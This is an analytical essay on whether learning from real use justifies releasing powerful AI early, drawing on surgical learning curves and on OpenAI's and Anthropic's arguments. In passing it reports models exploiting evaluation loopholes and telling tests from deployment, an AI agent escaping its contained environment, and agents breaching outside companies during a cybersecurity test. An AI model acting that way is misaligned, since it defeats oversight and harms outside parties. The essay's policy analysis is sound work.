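# Does Building Experience Justify Deploying Powerful AI Systems Early?

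## The argument and why surgery bears on it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) learn about their systems by studying them before anyone relies on them and by watching what happens once people do. When a system fails in use, people outside the laboratory bear part of the harm. Some developers nevertheless argue that they must release powerful systems early, because they can learn safety lessons from use that they cannot learn in the laboratory, and because holding back would leave that experience to less careful competitors. The dispute matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build systems at or near the highest current capability, because nobody has used their next system before.

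OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its mind about early release. It had expected one sudden jump to world-changing AI, but began to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, and it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. Releasing systems in order to learn from them is usually called iterative deployment.

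Surgery has long had a version of this problem, because surgeons can't become good at an operation without performing it, and some patient has to be the first.

### Five premises

The argument is easier to judge in pieces. It rests on five premises, any of which could turn out false while the others hold:

1. Some safety knowledge comes only from real use.
2. That knowledge transfers to more powerful systems.
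3. The harm done while learning is small or reversible.
4. Testing or narrower use would not yield the same knowledge more cheaply.
5. If careful developers hold back, less careful ones gain the experience and the lead.

Premise 1 is that safety comes from learning by doing, which requires using a technology and grows with use. The alternative is learning by waiting, in which knowledge comes from research and the passage of time. The premise also has some support from people who don't sell frontier models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* stresses how hard it is to anticipate every condition of use while a complex model is still being tested. But the essay uses this difficulty to explain why fields such as criminal justice and insurance adopt new models so slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson OpenAI draws. *International AI Safety Report 2026*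 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer reason to distrust tests. Models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. This makes real use more informative, but it also means that the developer knows less about a model before releasing it.

Transfer is the share of knowledge that still applies to a stronger system, and premise 2 needs it to be large. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Its model Astra shows why transfer is hard to estimate. In September 2026, Astra became the first model the company placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped model at that level can find unknown security holes and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets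 through them, without a human directing each step. Years of watching people misuse weaker chatbots may have taught the company a good deal about spotting abusive accounts but rather little about a system like Astra.

Premise 3 requires that harm be small or that deployment be reversible, and these conditions need different evidence. The size of the harm depends on rare disasters as well as average days, and a short period without a disaster is little evidence of how likely one is. Deployment is reversible only if the developer can withdraw the system and the harm stops when it does. A company can switch off a chatbot in minutes, but doing so does not recover hospital records that a criminal has already used the chatbot to steal.

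One can accept premise 1 and reject premise 4. Suppose that only real use would reveal a certain flaw, but that the first thousand users would reveal it. Real use would then be necessary, but the next hundred million users would teach developers nothing more about the flaw. Developers also have not exhausted the ways to learn without wide deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. It proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The chief executives of frontier companies did not commit to hosting such assessments until 2026.

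Premise 5 is about rivals, and no amount of study of a single system could settle it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers as seeing a choice between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost". Because OpenAI is a party to the race, its statement is weak evidence of how much the pause set it back, though probably good evidence that it worries about falling behind.

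Together, premises 1 to 4 mean that the value of what we learn from deployment outweighs its downsides. Premise 5 adds that holding back has downsides too. If only premise 5 were true, the argument would be a case for racing that didn't depend on learning.

### What developers mean by deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, and it usually begins inside the company that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the developer's own staff to be the first to use the most advanced systems, and think a growing number of these systems will never be released. Internal systems can have fewer restrictions and wider powers than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe staff working with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that may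 have permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. Internal use can therefore teach a developer how a system behaves when it has wide powers, but very little about what a fraudster would do with it. Outsiders learn even less, because internal use generates no user reports or press coverage and gives independent researchers nothing to examine.

A limited release gives access to selected outsiders, such as a few vetted security firms, while a general release gives access to anyone who signs up or pays. In both cases the model normally runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or an interface for other software. The developer can so monitor its use, change the safeguards quickly and, if necessary, shut the system down.

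Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, is different because anyone who downloads them has the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that such models can spread quickly and irreversibly, that nobody can monitor them centrally, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This is the worst case for the argument from experience. The developer cannot take the model back, so half of premise 3 no longer holds, and it cannot see most of the use it was supposed to learn from.

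*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release more finely, into six levels from fully closed to fully open, with gradual or staged access near the closed end. Staged release is easy to confuse with iterative deployment. In a staged release, the developer widens access to one system step by step, making a new decision at each step. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of systems, and the developer can give each one to the whole public on its first day.

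### Early in time, early relative to testing, early at large scale

"Early" can mean early by the calendar. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced on November 30, 2026 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks later than planned. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the main reason was to gain time to improve security around the weights and alignment, the match between what the model does and what its makers intend. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help improve later ones, so even internal use can come too early in this sense. Such delays are useful only if someone uses the time to do useful work.

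A release can also be early because testing is unfinished. A developer that finishes a model in January and releases it in December has still released early if the evaluators needed until March. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025) shows that the answer can depend on whether deployment means internal use or public release. The survey asked developers whether outside safety evaluations came before or after broad internal deployment. One answer was that outside tests for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) had come before it, and another was that outside testing had ended only after it. In the second case, testing "before deployment" meant before public release, when staff had already been using the model for some time. Testing may have to come earlier still, since the UK government's testers, in AI Security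 Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), see risks now emerging during development itself.

The third meaning of "early" is early deployment at large scale. The trade-offs depend on who can use a system and how many people can. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes this from whether the system is available at all, because few people may be able to use a model in practice even if it is open to everyone. Popular chatbots, by contrast, are easy for many people to use. By February 2026, leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users, according to Bengio and colleagues.

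A deployment can be early in one of these senses but not another, and much of the disagreement over early deployment comes from confusing them. For example, a developer could give a week-old system to two hundred vetted users, which is early in time but tiny in scale. Someone who accepts premise 1 has a reason to want that, but they also need premise 4 to justify expanding from two hundred users to two hundred million.

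### Safety experience and commercial experience

Using an AI system produces at least two kinds of knowledge. Safety experience is knowledge of how the system fails, how people abuse it and which safeguards work. Commercial experience is knowledge of what customers want, what they will pay and how to serve them cheaply. Both come from the same records, because developers collect user feedback and performance figures after release and use them to improve the product generally. As a rough test, a finding counts as safety experience if it changed a safeguard or a decision about release, and as commercial experience if it changed only the price or the selection of products.

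The distinction matters because only safety experience can justify harm done in the name of safety. A company gains commercial experience even if nobody investigates its failures, and this gives it a strong incentive to describe its launch as a way to learn. The two kinds of experience can also grow at different rates. Doubling the number of users roughly doubles the market data, but it adds to safety knowledge only if the new users do something new and someone at the company notices.

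Premise 5 looks different in this light. It would be good if careless developers gained more safety experience, since that might make them less careless. Careful developers fear losing the lead, but keeping it may not depend on release at all. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may cut back external deployment to gain a competitive advantage, because using a strong system in-house to automate AI research helps a company pull further ahead. To the extent that they are right, a company could withhold its most powerful systems from the public without falling behind, and "we must release or lose" would be false for those systems.

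### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how results change as someone repeats a task. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* traces the idea to the aircraft industry in 1936, where it linked improvements in making plane components to the workforce's growing experience. A simple curve has a starting level, a rate of improvement and a plateau where further practice stops helping.

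An invented operation makes this concrete. Suppose that a surgeon's first attempt carries a 20 percent risk of a complication, that a fully practised surgeon still faces 5 percent, and that every 20 operations halve the gap. The risk at operation number *n* is then

5% + 15% × (1/2)^((*n* − 1)/20).

The risk of a complication is 12.5 percent for the 21st patient, 8.75 percent for the 41st and about 5.5 percent for the 101st. Adding up the excess over 5 percent across all the patients shows that training this surgeon leads to about 4.4 extra complications, nearly all of them among the first hundred patients.

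To illustrate premise 2 with numbers, suppose the surgeon moves to a second operation with the same learning curve. If half of the skill transfers, the new curve starts at 12.5 percent and there are about 2.2 extra complications. If none transfers, there are 4.4, as with the first operation.

The number of people who start at once also matters. One surgeon who performs a thousand of these operations in a row will cause about 54 complications. A thousand beginners who each perform their first on the same morning will cause about 200, because none of them has had time to learn from the others. A sudden general release of an AI system is somewhat like the second case.

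A surgeon's performance can dip after the plateau when they start to accept harder cases, as *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery* describes. The same might happen with AI as users give it more important tasks. The choice of measure also matters, because surgical studies very often track operating time and blood loss, and a surgeon who has become faster has not necessarily become safer.

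It also matters whether the procedure is fixed. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* distinguishes surgeons who practise a settled operation from innovators who are still changing the operation while they learn it. AI developers are nearly always in the innovators' position.

### Why surgery is a useful test

The first reason is that surgeons learn by practicing on patients. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, called this "the uncomfortable truth about teaching" in a passage quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Uncertain Art* (2002). Patients have a right to the best available care, novices need practice, and hospitals have tended to deal with the conflict by keeping quiet about it. Gawande complained that "we want perfection without practice".

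Laboratory work helps up to a point. A new operation usually begins on simulators or animals, as *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* describes, but its later development, unlike a drug's, has remained largely unregulated. A drug is a standard product, whereas the result of an operation depends on the person performing it. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* adds that surgeons and manufacturers keep modifying technique and equipment in response to early cases. AI systems are similarly hard to test because developers keep updating them and users keep finding new uses for them.

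Surgeons also count their results, at least far more than AI developers do in public. The review *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery* covers 216 learning-curve studies from that branch of surgery alone, 203 of them about a new technique. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* (Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples, 2016) warns that a trial held before performance has settled may misjudge the operation, but that surgeons may have already made up their minds by the time a later trial starts. AI developers face much the same problem in deciding when to evaluate a system that is still changing and already winning users.

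Surgery is not a model of good conduct, but its history is useful for testing the five premises because it includes failures of learning as well as successes. Harmful procedures and devices have become widespread before anyone recognised their risks, and *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* shows that surgeons leave many of their changes in technique unrecorded.

The surgical profession has also had to decide who may try new procedures, on which patients, and when. Its most developed answer is the IDEAL framework. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* outlines how it guides a new procedure from preclinical work through first use in humans to long-term monitoring. An AI developer must likewise decide which teams may run a new system, with which abilities switched on, for which users, and after how much testing.

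## The case for deploying early

The case for early deployment rests on two arguments. The first is that developers need real use to learn (premises 1 and 2), which OpenAI has argued most fully. The second is that a careful developer loses too much by falling behind (premise 5), which Anthropic has argued most fully. The two support different actions, because OpenAI's reasoning is about releasing models and most of Anthropic's is about building them.

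### What OpenAI learned from its first customers

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers build applications on its models, including GPT-3, through an API. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company claimed that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

Its best evidence was that people misused GPT-3 in ways the staff had not focused on. The staff had worried most about influence operations (organised attempts to sway opinion by deception) and malicious software, and had designed their rules and detection systems with those dangers in mind. They then caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

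As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could produce, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When the company tried longer outputs with a few customers, it found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. Its staff came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater risk.

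Premise 1 is most convincing in this case. A laboratory can measure what a model can write, but the mistake about length concerned what propagandists would want, so more testing of the model would probably not have corrected it.

OpenAI had similar trouble with measurement. Existing academic tests often covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, or used multiple-choice questions that looked nothing like customers' requests. So the company developed its own measures of toxic output and built classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden content. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models. Experience with one model thus changed how the company made the next, which is how iterative deployment should work.

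OpenAI also found that safety research could make a model more appealing to customers. It had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as research on long-term alignment, and customers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. If customers prefer safer models, companies that sell models have a reason to make them safer. But OpenAI did not expect safety to help sales every time. More powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, and a company loses sales while it waits.

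A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the general claim that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company said it could not predict every beneficial use or abuse of its technology, and that real use let it build protections against actual misuse. It also reported making GPT-4 more accurate by using answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong.

None of this was an argument for releasing a model to everyone as soon as it works. OpenAI spent more than six months after training making GPT-4 safer before releasing it publicly, and said that later systems might need longer. GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private trials. The company reviewed customers' planned uses, limited how much they could use the models, and wanted to learn what it could at small scale before expanding. In 2022 it had only recently ended the waiting list for its API, so most of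 the lessons it described came from a period when it still controlled who got access. Those lessons are good evidence for premise 1 but give little support for going straight to general release.

The evidence has other weaknesses. OpenAI was describing its own success, and it published no count of incidents by type and no estimate of what a longer private trial would have found. OpenAI did say in a footnote that it was not suggesting every developer should copy its approach or that the approach would suit every AI system, since some models benefit more than others from study before deployment.

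### A steady climb or a sudden leap

By 2025, OpenAI had a theory of why this kind of learning should keep working as models became more powerful. The theory depends on how AI develops on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. OpenAI once expected a discontinuous path, with a sudden jump to AGI, but now expects a continuous one, with a gradual series of systems.

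If AI progress is discontinuous, developers can learn little about a future dangerous system from today's, because the two are so different. The most they can do is rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, so that good habits are in place when a dangerous one arrives. They would therefore lose little knowledge by holding a system back.

If AI progress is continuous, the system just before the first AGI will be almost as capable as the AGI, and will probably fail in similar ways and attract similar abusers. Deploying each system therefore helps its developer prepare for the next, and a developer that withholds one will know less when its successor arrives. For this reason, OpenAI concluded that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

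The company thinks people reacted differently to ChatGPT because they had different expectations of how AGI would arrive. Those who expected a sudden leap saw the release as a setback for AGI safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

OpenAI also counts the steady improvement of models as a safety advantage, because the world can get used to better capabilities a little at a time. This assumes that one large jump in capability causes more harm than several small jumps that add up to the same gain. Suppose, for example, that capability grows by one unit a month, and that each release causes harm equal to the square of the jump in capability since the last one. A developer that releases every three months makes four jumps of 3 units in a year, for a total harm of 4 × 3² = 36. A developer that releases once a year makes a single jump of 12 units, for a harm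 of 12² = 144.

The squaring represents the idea that large surprises overwhelm defences that can handle small ones. If harm were proportional to the size of the jump, the total would be 12 in both cases, and the only advantage of small jumps would be the chance to learn between them.

The example also illustrates the best argument against long secrecy. If a developer keeps training at full speed while withholding its models, the public eventually faces a bigger jump. More frequent releases make jumps smaller, but so does slower development. If capability grew at half the speed and releases still came every three months, reaching the same level would take two years and eight jumps of 1.5 units, for a total harm of 18. The argument for small surprises is therefore also a reason to favour slower development.

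OpenAI also argues that early release helps society prepare for more capable AI, regardless of what the developer learns. In 2023, it said that society must have time to adjust, that everyone affected should have a significant say in AI's development, and that first-hand experience had brought people into the discussion more effectively. For example, a bank that has encountered a few convincing fake voices can change its telephone checks before it faces thousands of such calls, and a legislator who has used a chatbot may ask better questions about later ones.

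Whether early release gives society more time to prepare depends on how it affects the rest of the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), described ChatGPT's release as a starting gun that massively increased both the use of AI and spending on it. If releasing a model six months earlier also brings its successor forward by six months, society gains no extra time to prepare for the successor.

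Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems, given proper precautions, but thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on the assumption that AI progress is continuous. He considers several past models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, plausible examples of sudden change. He expects the most important changes to come later, when existing safety methods may stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

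The disagreement is partly about what to measure, because steady progress on one measure can be a leap on another. Suppose a harmful project takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish the project about 1 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it will finish about 12 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 82 percent. Someone who tests only single steps will see gradual improvement, even though the system has gone from almost never finishing the project to usually finishing it. Learning from deployment works only if the dangerous abilities themselves grow smoothly enough that lessons from one model still apply to the next.

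### Where OpenAI sets limits

OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models might not apply to later ones. It called such insights "useful but not definitive" in warning against the assumption that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default. OpenAI also foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits. It would probably test such models in secure settings, and it might restrict them to trusted users or release only tools and technologies that the AI had developed.

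That last option would greatly change the argument. A company could use a very powerful model to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and release only the fixes. The public would get much of the benefit, but the company would learn almost nothing about how people would use or abuse the model.

On November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, but they also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman, as quoted by Landymore, said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases" and as human capabilities grow. This is still a plan to advance in steps, but each step depends on evidence of safety, which a successful product launch alone does not provide.

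### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 account, OpenAI presented its 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2 as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking, in which a developer treats a system with more caution than its apparent power warrants. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and was the first-listed author of the 2022 *Lessons learned*, publicly objected.

Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model. It let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. Many academic researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, and the full model months after that.

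Brundage argued that this release was already iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in increments, "with lessons shared at each step", and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He had taken part in the discussions about the release and said none of the caution came from expecting AGI to arrive in one leap.

The sequence of events supports Brundage. GPT-2 had a staged release, which can easily be part of iterative deployment. OpenAI's motives are harder to establish from outside. Brundage was there, but he was defending his own work, and OpenAI did not reply to Nolan's request for comment.

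This history affects what developers conclude when a feared harm fails to appear. If the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, developers should release sooner next time. Mowshowitz thinks this is hindsight. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it. OpenAI released it in steps to find out while the company could still turn the model off. Nothing much happened, but OpenAI could not have known this beforehand.

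Brundage's deeper concern was the burden of proof. He feared that OpenAI was treating worries as alarmist, and would "just keep shipping", unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's argument doesn't require that standard, because developers can learn a great deal from deployment and still be expected to show that the next deployment is safe enough.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another. Trager's condition amounts to premise 2, because less of what a developer has learned will transfer when the change is large.

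OpenAI's position also shifted. In 2022, it described starting with a small group of users as its ordinary practice. By 2025, it mentioned restricting models to trusted users mainly as something it might do if the models' risks became unacceptable. Its earlier statements therefore contained much of what critics of its later ones wanted.

### Why Anthropic wants to be at the frontier

Anthropic also believes in learning from experience, but its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the evidence that guides its safety research comes mostly from computational experiments, in which researchers train and evaluate models. These experiments require strong models, but a company can run them without releasing the models to customers.

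Anthropic gave several reasons why weaker models are not enough for safety research. The problems that concern it most, such as a model successfully deceiving people, might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods and safety properties change as models grow, because they care most about models that don't exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce compelling evidence of the danger.

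The last reason could lead to restraint. Anthropic considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said that its role would then be to sound the alarm. It also warned that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. If so, good results with today's models, whether from experiments or from millions of users, would be poor evidence about later models.

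Researchers who study older models could quickly fall behind the frontier. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that the computation used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold every year. At that rate, a researcher working on a two-year-old model is studying a system trained with about a sixteenth of the computation used for the newest one.

Anthropic added that researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or change its training need to work inside a company that develops such models, because customer-style access to someone else's model is not enough. This argument was stronger when frontier developers gave very few outsiders close access to their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun to give outside evaluators the employee-like access that GovAI proposed.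 If rivals gave safety researchers similar access, and let them run experiments as well as inspect models, fewer of those researchers would need a frontier company of their own.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research motivated by safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it feared that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier.

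### What a developer might lose by pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Version 3.0* (2026) was less absolute, and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, Anthropic argued, though it said this situation "has not yet arisen". It kept the same wording in *Responsible Scaling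 Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect in July 2026.

The passage moves quickly from a pause to the loss of research. Spelled out, the steps would be something like this:

1. Rivals release better models, customers switch to them, and the paused company loses revenue.
2. With less revenue, and perhaps less patient investors, it cannot pay for the computing power to train another frontier model.
3. Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems leave.
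4. Without the computing power and the staff, it has no frontier model to study, and its safety research falls behind.
5. Other companies, customers and governments pay less attention to what it recommends.

The financial steps are plausible, but they take time. A company that is three months ahead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. Even a company with no lead can keep selling its existing models for a while, though it will lose customers as better ones appear. The position argument is therefore much stronger against a long or indefinite pause than against a short delay.

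Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. If the company clearly leads with a model that could dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is weaker than a commitment.

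Some researchers would leave a company that paused, but others might prefer to work there. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Nolan recounts that Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, said he left because safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People like Leike might leave a company because it refused to pause.

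Staying at the frontier may be necessary for some safety research, but a company with plenty of computing power does not necessarily devote it to safety. OpenAI promised Leike's team 20 percent of its computing power, and half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company never delivered it.

Influence is the benefit for which Anthropic has the most evidence. When explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that the ideas behind such frameworks had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei describes one way Anthropic influences other companies, as part of what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies become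 much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

This testimony comes from an interested party, and companies facing the same public pressure might have adopted similar policies anyway. Anthropic also admitted that its policy had mostly failed to create agreement about the risks, and that government action had been slow. Amodei thinks a company has more influence on others when it leads, but can have some without leading. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer that stays ahead to gain influence has to weigh that influence against the acceleration it causes.

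We should be wary of the argument from position because any company with a careless rival could use it to excuse almost any release. Version 3.0 partly guards against this. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. In November he still considered a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the industry to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

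### Building a model without releasing it

Nearly everything Anthropic says about research supports building frontier models rather than releasing them. For example, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It began deploying Claude later, once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. In the meantime, its researchers could study a strong model without the company pushing its competitors to respond.

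In late 2026, Anthropic again separated release from training. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model, which was a separate decision. A company can take either step without the other. A company that pauses release loses sales, but its researchers can still use its newest model. If it pauses training, that model eventually becomes outdated.

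Money is the main link between building a system and releasing it. A company that depends on sales has to release something to pay for its next training run. A company with a rich parent or patient investors has more freedom, and either kind of company could sell access to a limited group of vetted customers. Internal use may also help a company keep its lead, as Stix and colleagues argued. So "we must release" is partly a claim about a company's finances, and it may not be true of every frontier developer.

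OpenAI's argument gives a non-commercial reason for release, because researchers who study a model in private will not discover what spammers want from it. But the company's own early experience suggests that a limited release can reveal much of this. Developers can also learn from one another's deployments. If the first company to release a model publishes what goes wrong, as Brundage says OpenAI did with GPT-2, its rivals can learn many of the lessons without repeating the exposure. Developers therefore have less reason to gain the experience themselves as they share such lessons more openly.

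The two arguments also partly conflict. OpenAI's argument favours frequent releases with small changes. Anthropic's argument allows a company to keep a strong model private for as long as it can afford to. If the company then trains a stronger one, the public faces a larger jump at the next release. A developer that accepts both arguments has to slow its training or release its models to at least a small group as it goes along.

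## The case for testing first and releasing in small steps

Some opponents of early deployment want developers to hold back powerful systems, or stop building them, until someone has shown that the risks are manageable. They mostly doubt that lessons transfer and that the harm will stay small (premises 2 and 3). Others accept that developers learn from real use, but reject premise 4 because they think developers could learn most of the same lessons from a small number of users. A good argument against a pause may not apply to a narrow release.

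### Calls for a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", as quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and pointed out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies. It drew 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, but the laboratories kept training.

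A six-month pause ends on a fixed date, even if no one has learned anything by then. The institute's 2025 statement instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. Under this proposal, developers have to show that going ahead is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that Brundage complained about.

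By 2026, many people building AI systems wanted at least the option of slowing down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. A petition supporting it, Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, lists an outright ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and harsh penalties for companies that violate the ban.

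The most detailed recent version comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then seek an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

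These proposals restrict development as well as release because a system can harm outsiders before it is released. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents breached outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing first protects the public only if the developer can contain the test.

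The usual objection to a pause is that it may leave everyone worse off when it ends. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls halting progress and resuming it from a worse position a blunder. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* describes one way this could happen. Progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a pause, so powerful AI would arrive later but the most dangerous period would be shorter, leaving less time to react. This is a serious problem for a six-month pause with no plan for what follows, but less so for a pause that lasts until developers meet safety conditions, or one that governments use to set up rules for afterwards.

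Views of a pause also depend heavily on how likely people think a catastrophe is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the claim that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless alignment researchers get much more time. It asks people who consider this far-fetched what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Many objections to a pause rest on doubts about that claim.

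### What success with weaker systems proves

Anthropic wanted to study frontier models partly because larger models might behave in ways nobody expected. Critics of its *Core views* thought this was a reason to stop scaling. They pointed to Anthropic's own research, in which models could hardly do three-digit addition, but a slightly larger one got about 80 percent of the answers right. They argued that a developer that can't predict when arithmetic will appear also can't predict when a dangerous ability will.

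One critic proposed that, before training anything larger, Anthropic should test its understanding by working out how new abilities emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and whether anyone could have predicted them. Researchers who can't explain the difference between two existing models have little basis for confidence about the next one.

An Anthropic researcher replied that the company learned a lot by trying the obvious safety methods and seeing what happened. In the worst scenarios, simple methods appear to work and then fail abruptly, and nobody can study that failure without first having the methods. This is a good defence of experiments. But the researcher also said that opinion at Anthropic averaged out to roughly equal odds on the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and agreed that a one-in-three chance of the last would be terrifying.

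Deployers can fairly answer that imperfect lessons are better than none, and that weaker systems are the only ones anyone can study. But while deception by a weak model is a strong warning about its successors, a lack of deception is less reassuring, because the model may just be too weak to try it.

If capabilities grow exponentially, developers have another reason not to wait for visible harm. Mowshowitz argues that a developer that refuses to respond "too early" will inevitably respond too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles in strength every six months and a safeguard takes a year to build. A developer that starts building the safeguard when the first harm appears will finish when the ability is four times as strong.

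### What Amodei would do with more time

In January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI development was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

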